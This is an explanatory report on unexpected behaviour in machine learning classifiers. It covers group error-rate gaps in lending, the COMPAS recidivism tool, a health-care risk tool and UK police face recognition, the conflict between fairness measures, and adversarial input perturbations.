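# Unexpected behaviour in machine learning models: bias, sensitivity to small input changes, and the effects on trust and legal adoption

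## What counts as unexpected behaviour in a machine learning model

A machine learning model is a computer program that derives its rule for turning inputs into outputs from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows a rule that somebody wrote. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) points out that much of the AI used in industry and government is narrower than chatbots and image generators. It predicts an outcome or proposes an action, such as granting a loan or ordering another scan. Developers usually judge such a model by how often it is right on cases they kept aside for testing. A model can do well by that measure and still make far more mistakes about one group of people than about another, reverse its decision when a trivial detail of the input changes, or answer differently after a routine retraining.

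### How a classifier reaches a decision

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" or "refuse". A lender could train one on its records of past loans. Each record, called a training example, contains what the lender knew about the applicant at the time (income, debts, years of credit history) and whether the applicant later repaid or defaulted. Training starts with a formula that has many adjustable numbers. An algorithm changes these numbers step by step until the formula's outputs are as close as possible, on average, to the recorded outcomes.

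The formula usually yields a score, and the decision comes later. For the lender, the score estimates the probability, between 0 and 1, that the applicant will repay. The lender then picks a decision threshold and approves everyone who scores above it. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, derives the threshold from the cost of mistakes. The threshold is 0.5 if wrong approvals and wrong refusals cost the same, and higher if wrong approvals cost more. Suppose a default loses the lender four times what a repaid loan earns. An applicant with repayment probability p is then worth accepting when p exceeds 4(1 − p), which means p must be above 0.8. This lender would turn away many people who would probably have repaid.

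Before training, the developers set some records aside, because a flexible enough formula can memorise its training examples. Test accuracy is the share of these held-out records on which the model's decision matches the known outcome. Even on held-out records, accuracy is a crude measure. Christian Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* gives the example of a cancer screening programme in which about one person in 2,000 has the disease. A program that always answers "no cancer" is right more than 99.9% of the time but detects no cases. Researchers therefore often also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Like accuracy, AUC is an average, but it is taken over pairs of cases.

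### What 94% accuracy leaves out

Suppose the lender tests its model on 10,000 applicants whose outcomes it knows, and that they fall into two groups.

| | Applicants | Correct decisions | Mistakes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,000 | 8,595 | 405 | 95.5% |
| Group B | 1,000 | 805 | 195 | 80.5% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 9,400 | 600 | 94.0% |

The overall accuracy of 94% in the bottom line is correct, but an executive who saw only that figure could not work out the accuracy for each group. Group B makes up a tenth of the applicants but accounts for nearly a third of the mistakes. The overall figure would be the same if the model were 94% accurate for both groups, or if it were 99% accurate for group A and 49% accurate for group B, which is about as accurate as a coin toss.

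Test accuracy also doesn't measure how easily a decision near the threshold can change. With the threshold at 0.8, an applicant who scores 0.803 gets the loan. If a slightly different entry for monthly income, within rounding error of the first, lowers the score to 0.798, the same person is refused. Test accuracy includes only whether the decision on the submitted form was right or wrong.

Accuracy is an average-case measure. A worst-case measure is the poorest result across a collection, such as the accuracy for the least accurate group or the accuracy after the most damaging input change up to a stated size. For the lender's two groups, the worst-case accuracy is 80.5%. Worst-case figures take more work to produce because someone has to specify the collection and search it. They are also noisier because one small group can determine the result by chance.

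Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, ran such a search on models that classify gender from photographs of faces. They combined demographic attributes such as race and age with conditions such as lighting and image quality, and dropped combinations with too few pictures for a stable estimate. They found groups for which accuracy was up to 26.43 percentage points lower than the model's overall accuracy. The size of the gap depends heavily on how the groups are chosen. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a model that detects an enlarged heart. Its accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across subgroups that a discovery method found in the data, a wider range than across groups defined by hospital records, such as racial groups. Part of that range may come from how common the condition was in each subgroup, which varied from 8% to 61%.

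Blattner and Nelson (2021) found a close counterpart to the loan example in American data. In *How Costly is Noise?*, they linked the credit records of 50 million consumers to property and demographic data. A widely used credit score predicted later default less well for minority and low-income mortgage applicants, with an AUC 7% to 9% lower. Because a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, Blattner and Nelson looked at whether those applicants repaid other loans, such as car loans.

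### The definition and its borders

Unexpected behaviour is an output pattern that violates a requirement people took for granted and that average test accuracy does not reveal.

Unexpected behaviour differs from ordinary error because it forms a pattern. A lender that adopts a model with 94% accuracy accepts about 600 mistakes in every 10,000 decisions, and one applicant who defaults after a high score is one of them. Developers would reject a calendar function that got a single date wrong, but as *Machine Learning in Production* argues, one wrong prediction is no reason to reject a model. If a third of the mistakes fall on a tenth of the applicants, however, the behaviour is unexpected, because nobody agreed to that distribution of mistakes.

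A software bug is a departure from what somebody specified. In *Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems*, Santhanam (2020) notes that traditional quality control centres on such departures, but a learned function has no specification to depart from. The code around the model can still contain bugs, but bugs and unexpected behaviour can each occur without the other. Wu, E and Chen (2026) illustrate this with a pilot experiment in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*. They trained three standard classifiers on a small heart disease dataset, then deliberately reversed the sign of every blood pressure reading and retrained. The AUC changed by at most 0.007, presumably because a retrained model can give the reversed input the opposite weight. One of the models without the planted bug, a logistic regression with an AUC of 0.871, lowered a patient's risk score as cholesterol rose,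 which contradicts medical knowledge. The test set held only 61 patients, so the exact rates in the study mean little, but both cases occurred regardless of those rates.

The last related problem is the fall in accuracy when a model is used on data unlike its training data, as when a lender trains its model in a boom and a recession follows. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists this as a separate failure, called distributional shift. Test accuracy doesn't guarantee accuracy on such data, whereas the gap between groups A and B exists in the lender's own test data.

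The border between distributional shift and unexpected behaviour is less clear than the other two. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, built 1,000 genetic scores for predicting eye pressure, all about equally good on British test subjects. Their performance varied widely on "non-British" subjects, and how well a score did on British subjects was a very poor predictor of how well it did on the others (a rank correlation of 0.135). If all 1,000 had declined by the same amount, distributional shift would be enough to describe the result. Because scores that had looked interchangeable performed so differently, the result is closer to unexpected behaviour.

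### Whose expectation, and why training omits it

Whether a model's behaviour is unexpected depends on whose expectation it violates. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" in an older, neutral sense to mean deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. A model can meet the statistical standard and breach the moral and legal ones. The lender wants profitable loans, and 94% may satisfy it. An applicant in group B expects the same care as anybody else. A regulator expects the model to follow the rules on protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race, sex or age whose use in decisions the law restricts. In medicine the expectation is often the clinician's. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study of prostate cancer, examines what happens when a risk model violates requirements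 that clinicians expect it to meet.

Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system is for, uses the notation D, S ⊨ R to mean that, given assumptions D about the world, a system that behaves as S will satisfy the requirements R. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies this notation to machine learning. In ordinary software somebody writes S, but in machine learning S comes from the data and D often stays implicit, so people may never check S against R.

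Training minimises the average loss, (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the model's output for applicant i, yᵢ is the recorded outcome, and ℓ is a penalty that grows with the mismatch between them. The sum has one term for each applicant, but none for the difference between two groups, the same applicant with a slightly different income, or the model that another training run would have produced. Reducing the average loss can even widen the gap between groups. In the loan example, one percentage point of accuracy equals 90 correct decisions in group A and 10 in group B, so a change that gained one point in group A and lost eight in group B would raise overall accuracy.

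When several models satisfy the training objective equally well, arbitrary details of training determine which one is produced. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification and illustrate it with a textbook epidemic model in which the transmission rate β and the duration of infection D are unknown. Early case counts depend almost entirely on the growth rate β − 1/D, so many pairs of values fit them equally well. Those pairs predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude, and the pair the algorithm returns depends on where its search started.

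Writing the missing requirement into the objective may not be enough to correct the behaviour. Blattner and Nelson gave disadvantaged groups more weight in the loss, and also trained separate models for each group, but neither step did much to close the gap in predictive accuracy. About half of that gap came from the credit files themselves, which were thinner or differed in other ways. Aslam and colleagues tried several remedies on their face classifiers, including one that directly minimises the loss of the worst-off group, but none removed the gaps consistently across datasets and model types. The missing requirement explains why unexpected behaviour can go unnoticed during development, but it accounts for only some of that behaviour.

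### Sorting by what is compared

No single output looks wrong on its own, so finding unexpected behaviour always takes a comparison, and the type of comparison is a convenient way to classify the behaviour. An auditor can compare results for two groups, as in the table above, or outputs for two nearly identical inputs, such as the two loan forms that differ by a rounding error. An auditor can also compare answers to the same input on different occasions. A trained loan classifier normally returns the same score for the same form every time, so the lender would compare scores from before and after retraining. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so its answers can vary from one minute to the next.

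D'Amour and colleagues stress-test models using much the same comparisons. They evaluate models group by group and on altered copies of an input, and they repeat the tests on models that differ only in the random seed used in training. Siva Kumar and colleagues instead divide failures by whether an adversary caused them. That helps a security team, but it separates cases that belong together. A typing slip or a deliberate edit can move an applicant's income figure across the threshold, and the model responds identically to both.

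Some cases involve both small input changes and the treatment of groups. When Wu and colleagues changed only the recorded sex of each heart patient, the risk score moved by at least 0.05 for between 28% and 87% of patients, depending on the model. Whether this counts as unexpected depends largely on the requirement behind the comparison. Wu and colleagues assume that sex should make no difference to the prediction, but sex is a recognised risk factor for heart disease, and they had not yet asked clinicians to review their rules. The same result would be much harder to defend for a loan applicant.

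### When a model correctly learns an unjust pattern

A model can be equally accurate for everybody and still produce unjust results. Health systems in the United States relied on a commercial risk tool to pick patients for extra care. Such tools often predict future medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues examined one and found that it predicted spending equally well for Black and White patients, but its results were still biased against Black patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* attributes this bias to unequal access to care. White patients were more likely to seek treatment, so they had higher costs than equally sick Black patients, who were therefore less likely to be selected for extra care.

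An auditor who compared how accurately the model predicted spending for the two groups would have found no gap, because the gap appears only when the predictions are measured against actual illness. The case therefore belongs among the comparisons between groups, but the auditor must first decide which record to treat as the truth. It also fits the definition of unexpected behaviour, since the programme was meant to reach the patients with the greatest need, and an auditor could not have seen from the accuracy of the spending predictions that it was failing to do so.

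In a harder case, group B really does default more often, because past exclusion left its members with smaller savings. The records are accurate and the model has learned them correctly. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) discusses a distinction, due to Mitchell and colleagues, between statistical bias, a gap between the world and the data about it, and societal bias, a gap between the world as it should be and the world as it is. Better records can correct only the first. Comparing approval rates will show a difference between the groups, but it cannot settle the moral or legal question of whether that difference breaches a requirement. A lender that knew about the past exclusion would also have little reason to call the difference unexpected.

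### Two claims about the consequences

Writers on these behaviours often claim that they erode trust in machine learning and keep models out of fields where the law constrains decisions. Santhanam raised early versions of both concerns in 2020, when the adoption of AI for critical business tasks lagged well behind the technology. But that paper lists fairness and reliability among the reasons for the lag, along with a shortage of skilled staff and the lack of a data strategy, and does not separate their effects. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* warned in 2025 that deploying a model biased against a protected class could be illegal. That warning does not show that legal risk stops anyone from deploying such a model. As of 2021, American mortgage lenders relied heavily on the kind of credit scores that Blattner and Nelson found less informative about minority applicants.

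## Biased predictions and unequal error rates between groups

Whether a model treats two groups equally depends on which statistic is compared. A lender might reject the same share of applicants from each group, yet many more of those rejected in one group would have repaid their loans. Researchers have therefore proposed several measures of group fairness, which requires some statistic to be equal across groups. In the best-known dispute over model bias, the two sides relied on different statistics, and simple algebra shows that an imperfect model could not have made both equal across the groups.

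### The main measures

Each measure uses four counts, which an auditor takes separately for each group. A "positive" is a person who has the outcome the classifier is meant to predict, such as a default, a disease or a new arrest. True positives (TP) are people the model flags who have the outcome, and false positives (FP) are people it flags who do not. True negatives (TN) are people it leaves unflagged who do not have the outcome, and false negatives (FN) are people it leaves unflagged who do.

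| Measure | Formula | Name of the requirement that groups be equal |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | Statistical or demographic parity |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Error rate balance (together with FNR) |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | Error rate balance (together with FPR) |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | Predictive parity |

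The names in the last column come from Chouldechova (2017), *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Calibration is a related requirement that covers the whole range of scores. Among people with any given score, the same share must turn out positive in every group.

The false positive rate and the positive predictive value both depend on the number of people wrongly flagged, but they have different denominators. If a lender refuses applicants flagged as likely defaulters, the false positive rate is the share of reliable borrowers it refuses, and the positive predictive value is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. Reliable borrowers have reason to care about the false positive rate, and the lender about the positive predictive value.

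Statistical parity does not take outcomes into account, so a lender could achieve it by refusing applicants at random until the groups' approval rates matched. Kusner and Loftus, in a 2020 *Nature* article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, report the criticism that statistical parity makes little sense for some decisions. For example, equal arrest rates for men and women would be an odd goal for violent crime, because men commit much more of it.

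### Bias, unequal outcomes and discrimination

Statistical bias is systematic error in which a group's scores are consistently higher or lower than its members' actual outcomes. An unequal outcome is a difference in selection rates between groups, whatever its cause. If group B defaults on loans more often than group A and a lender's scores are accurate, group B's higher refusal rate is an unequal outcome without statistical bias. If group B instead defaults less often but the model overstates its risk, the two groups can have the same refusal rate even though the scores are biased.

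None of the measures in the table is equivalent to unlawful discrimination, which is a legal conclusion that a court or regulator reaches under a particular statute. The term "disparate impact" can mislead because Chouldechova uses it for any unintended and disproportionate harm to a group, while in law it refers to a theory under which such harm can make a neutral practice unlawful.

### The COMPAS dispute

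COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Defendants answer a questionnaire, and the software returns a risk score from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. Its reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. They kept those scored before trial and matched them to public criminal records by name and date of birth. For the main comparison they had 7,214 defendants with two years of follow-up. They treated a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending, and they counted anyone with a new arrest within two years as a reoffender. Their counts give these rates:

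| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high (selection rate) | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its claim of bias on the error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their White counterparts to have received a medium or high score, and White reoffenders were far more likely than Black reoffenders to have received a low one. Overall accuracy, calculated from the same counts, was similar (64% for Black defendants and 67% for White defendants), so an auditor who compared only accuracy would have missed the difference in error rates.

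Northpointe, the developer, replied that the right test was predictive parity, and that COMPAS passed it. A medium or high score was followed by reoffending about equally often in both groups (last row of the table). Flores and colleagues, who also criticised the investigation, found that COMPAS was calibrated. ProPublica answered that such tests might satisfy the judges who use the scores, but that the results look very different to defendants wrongly classed as future criminals.

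Chouldechova reanalysed the data and found that both sides' factual claims were correct. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at the cut-off ProPublica used, but its error rates differed between groups at every cut-off. The difference was still large at the higher cut-off suggested by some critics, who thought ProPublica's was too low.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a mistake in assembling the dataset left too many reoffenders in it. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the predictive values. It has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding still holds.

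### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova's explanation is an identity that connects the error rates to the base rate p, the share of a group that has the outcome. In a group of N people, Np have the outcome, and the model correctly flags (1 − FNR)·Np of them. By the definition of predictive value, each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones on average. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the N(1 − p) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

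FPR = [p/(1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV)/PPV] · (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, two groups of 1,000 people each might have a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3, with the predicted outcome occurring in 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second. In the first group, the model correctly flags 350 people and wrongly flags 150 of the 500 without the outcome, a false positive rate of 30%. In the second, it correctly flags 140 people and wrongly flags 60 of the 800 without the outcome, a false positive rate of 7.5%.

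| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | about 13% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the model misses the same share of positives in each, but a person without the outcome is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged in the group with the higher base rate. To lower that group's false positive rate to 13%, the developers have to change either the PPV or the FNR. If they keep the PPV at 0.7, the FNR rises to 0.7, and the model misses 350 of the 500 positives. If they keep the FNR at 0.3, the PPV has to rise to about 0.84. That requires a more accurate model for this group, and a flag would then be more reliable in this group than in the other.

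The identity also gives a rough estimate of how much of the COMPAS gap in false positive rates the base rates account for. If both groups had had the predictive value and false negative rate of all defendants combined (61% and 37%), the false positive rates would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants, compared with the actual 45% and 23%. The gap in false negative rates, which the base rates do not determine, came from applying one cut-off to two groups with different score distributions, as White defendants' scores clustered at the low end.

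Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They required calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the predicted outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who do not. All three conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. They can hold approximately only if the data come close to one of those two cases. The proof makes no assumption about how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a human judge who estimates risk.

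Better prediction reduces the conflict. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the two groups in the worked example would have false positive rates of 10% and about 4%.

### Where the gaps come from

**Unrepresentative data.** Training minimises average error, so the model tends to be most accurate for the groups that supply the most examples. Kusner and Loftus argue that if face detection software struggles with Black faces, its developers probably trained it mostly on White ones. A group's records can also be less informative, like the thin credit files in Blattner and Nelson's study, or they can be selective. For example, a lender that used to refuse nearly everyone in group B has repayment records only for the few it approved, who may be quite unlike the rest.

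**Biased labels.** A model learns from labels, which are recorded outcomes, and these records can be wrong more often for one group than for another. Suppose 40% of people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, but the police catch three quarters of them in one and half in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 30% and 20%, and a model trained on them will rate the first neighbourhood as riskier. Testing will not expose the error if the test labels come from the same police records. The COMPAS figures may have the same problem, because ProPublica could observe arrests but not crimes. We cannot tell from the Broward County data how much of the difference between the recorded reoffending rates of 51% and 39% reflects behaviour and how much reflects policing.

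Accurate records can still lead to biased predictions if a model is trained to predict the wrong thing. The fullest example is an American health care tool that used predicted spending to measure medical need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the tool using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They had access to its inputs, outputs and objective, which is rare for a commercial product. The tool used each patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs the next year. The hospital automatically referred patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost to a programme of extra care, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

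Black and White patients with the median score went on to have similar costs, at $5,147 and $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The two findings are compatible because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients were insured, so lack of coverage cannot be the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, and distrust of doctors, but they could not measure how much each one contributed.

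To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile of risk scores with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at that threshold were equally ill. The Black share of the group above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on illness recorded after the prediction, which no real tool could use. In a more realistic test, they trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The illness model was less effective at identifying expensive patients, as those it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

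The manufacturer's choice was defensible. One aim of the programme was to save money, and costs are easy to measure from insurance claims. When a professional society reviewed the ten most widely used tools of this kind, it also judged them by how well they predicted cost.

A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected attribute without naming it. Suppose applicants come from only two postcodes of equal size, and 90% of those in the first belong to group A while 90% of those in the second belong to group B. A model that refuses everyone in the second postcode refuses 90% of group B and 10% of group A, even though group membership is not one of its inputs. Few real proxies are this crude, and many also help to make the prediction. A defendant's number of previous offences probably helps to predict the next arrest, but Kusner and Loftus point out that it can also reflect past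 racial bias in policing. They conclude that developers who want to exclude every biased input may have to choose between removing all the data and keeping biased data.

### Face recognition in British policing

The most detailed recent measurements of a deployed model are of the facial recognition software that British police use to search for suspects. An officer submits a picture, such as a security camera image, and the software compares it with photographs taken when people were detained. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run about 25,000 searches a month against roughly 19 million images. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the version in use, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5.

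The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a reference set of about 180,000 custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. In 3,513 searches the volunteer's own picture was in the reference set, and the software ranked it first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches the volunteer's picture was absent, so any match was false. The software scores how similar two faces are, and the operator can set a minimum score for returning a match. The table shows the share of searches that found the right person, then the share that produced a false match.

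| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, a more than twentyfold difference that the figure for all Black subjects does not show. The test included just 60 Black women, and the 9.9% has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large gap. The absolute rates are a poor guide to real searches because the police database is about a hundred times larger than the reference set, which creates more chances of a false match.

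A false match harms the person in the database whom the software wrongly proposes, not the person in the submitted picture. Who is harmed also depends on whom the police are looking for. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70 as if the submitted pictures had the same mix of race and sex as national arrests. Black women make up about 1% of those arrests but were 9% of the top-ranked false matches, while White men make up 69% of the arrests and were 29% of the false matches. The calculation still used a balanced reference set, but the real database is unlikely to be balanced.

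Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher match threshold. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month. The authorities would not disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office puts the software's success rate at its operational setting above 99%. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

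A model may also be biased because it is old. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes the manufacturer as saying that later versions have much less bias. The Home Office has bought a product from another company, Idemia, and its *Summary* (2025) of the tests reports that at some settings the product is accurate and shows no significant differences between groups. In November 2026 the police inspectorate still found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

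A finding of "no significant difference" between groups can be weak evidence that their error rates are equal. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), volunteers walked past street cameras while software compared passers-by with a watchlist. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, only three volunteers triggered a false alert: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. The laboratory classed the software as equitable at that setting because three cases were too few to establish a difference, but they were also too few to rule one out. At a threshold of 50, the same volunteers triggered more false alerts, and the difference between groups was significant.

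### The argument from unequal circumstances

Defenders of a model with unequal error rates can argue that the difference reflects unequal circumstances. If one group reoffends or defaults more often, an accurate model will flag a larger share of its members. Chouldechova's identity shows that if the flags are also equally reliable for both groups, the error rates will differ. On this view, ProPublica mistook a consequence of the base rates for a defect in COMPAS.

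The algebra behind unequal error rates is sound, but it doesn't change their effect on the people misclassified. As Kleinberg and colleagues note, people who will not reoffend have done nothing to warrant higher scores than people in another group who also will not reoffend. Chouldechova calculates the effect of a simple policy that gives everyone rated high-risk a longer penalty. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference between groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and an extra penalty of 12 months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than White defendants who would not. The seriousness of the gap depends on how the court uses the score. If a high score led to help instead of punishment, a false positive would harm the defendant much less,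 or even benefit them.

The argument also assumes that the records measure the circumstances correctly. Arrests may not reflect offending, and spending did not reflect illness. Even accurate records can reflect earlier unfairness. Kusner and Loftus give the example of people with disabilities who struggle to repay loans because employers discriminate against them. A lender that approved the same share of reliable borrowers with and without disabilities would pass the test of equal error rates, but the test would not capture the discrimination that made some people with disabilities unreliable borrowers.

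The argument that software reflects differences in behaviour between groups hardly applies to face recognition. When the person in the picture is not in the database, every match is wrong, so there is no difference in behaviour to reflect. The laboratory photographed its volunteers under the same range of conditions and balanced the reference set. The most likely explanation is therefore that the software tells faces apart better in some groups than in others, though the test did not investigate why.

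The argument is therefore strongest where the label is reliable and the base rates really differ. In those cases, some inequality is unavoidable, and people have to judge which measure matters most for the decision.

### What the corrections achieve and cost

Removing a protected attribute stops the model from using it directly, but the model can still use proxies or be trained to predict a bad target, as the health care tool was even though it excluded race. Removal can also introduce errors. Broward County used the same COMPAS test for men and women, although Northpointe offered one designed for women. ProPublica found that 61% of men labelled high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women, so the same label overstated women's risk relative to men's. An organisation that stops collecting the attribute also cannot check for such errors.

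Reweighting makes mistakes about a smaller group count for more during training. If group B supplies a tenth of the loan records, the developers can multiply its part of the loss by nine, so that both groups contribute equally. A small gain in accuracy for group A would no longer outweigh a much larger drop for group B. This usually lowers accuracy for group A. Counting a record nine times adds no new information about group B, and it makes the model more sensitive to the quirks of the group's few records. This may partly explain why reweighting did so little for the credit scores that Blattner and Nelson studied. If the labels are biased, reweighting only gives the biased labels more influence.

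Group-specific thresholds change the decisions but not the risk scores. In the worked example with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, suppose that the scores are calibrated and that half of the flagged people in each group have a score of 0.8 and the other half 0.6. Raising the threshold above 0.6 only for the group with the higher base rate reduces its false positive rate from 30% to 10%, close to the other group's 13%. But the model then misses 300 of that group's 500 positives, up from 150. Two people with a score of 0.6 also receive different decisions if they belong to different groups. The method requires the organisation to know and use the protected attribute for every decision, which the law may restrict.

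The British police chiefs instead raised the threshold for everyone. This treats equal scores the same, but it may shift the inequality from false matches to missed matches. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.90 eliminated false matches for every group, but the software found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian subjects, 91% for White subjects and 87% for Black subjects. At 0.80, all three figures were close to 99%.

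Human review is often the last safeguard, but the evidence for it is discouraging. When doctors could overrule the health care tool, 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the figure would have been 18.3% if the scores had been followed without regard to race, and 29.2% if the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions had been selected. British police must check every face match and look for other evidence before acting on it. Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectors found that some investigators did not know this and that, in a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on the results.

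Changing the model's target from spending to illness helped Black patients more than the doctors' discretion did, and it did not require race as an input. The change was possible only because the hospital had records of both. A court that wanted a risk score to predict actual offences instead of arrests would have no record of those offences.

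## Small input changes that flip the output

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a slightly altered copy that looks the same to people. Most of the research on such changes concerns images, because the thousands of numbers that make up a picture can change slightly without a visible difference. The mathematics applies to any classifier, including the lender's.

### Measuring a small change

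A digital image is a list of numbers, each of which gives the brightness of one colour at one point. Developers usually rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. Adding a perturbation δ to an image x produces the altered image x + δ. A classifier f has local robustness at x, up to size ε, if

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

If f classifies x correctly and some δ within the limit changes the output, x + δ is an adversarial example. One adversarial example disproves local robustness at x, but establishing robustness takes a mathematical proof. A search that finds no adversarial example isn't sufficient, because it may have missed one. Researchers therefore usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a specified attack.

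The symbol ‖δ‖ stands for the size of the perturbation, which most studies measure in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets every number in the image move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image file. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 limit restricts the total change, so it permits a large change to a single number. Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, an attacker could move one number by half its range, or all 3,072 numbers in a 32-by-32 colour image by about two brightness steps each.

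### When the correct answer changes too

These definitions compare the new output with the old one, which works only if a perturbation within the limit leaves the correct answer unchanged. If the perturbation turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, the model should change its output, but the change would still count as a failure.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For 100 test digits, a program searched the training images for the most similar example of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label for 37% of the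 automatically altered digits and 88% of the handmade ones.

The researchers tested the altered digits on a model that its developers had proved to be at least 87% accurate under any change of this size. Its outputs matched the human labels for 63% of the automatically altered digits and only 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the output would stay the same even when the alteration changed which digit people saw. On the automatically altered digits that people relabelled, a model with no defence matched the human label 51% of the time, compared with between 8% and 27% for five robust models.

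A limit of 0.4 is far larger than the 4/255 or 8/255 typically used in studies of photographs. But a smaller limit does not remove the difficulty, because the smallest change that alters the correct answer varies from one input to the next. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that a perfect distance measure would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Under such a measure, images of the same object would always be closer together than images of different objects, so anyone could classify a new image by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

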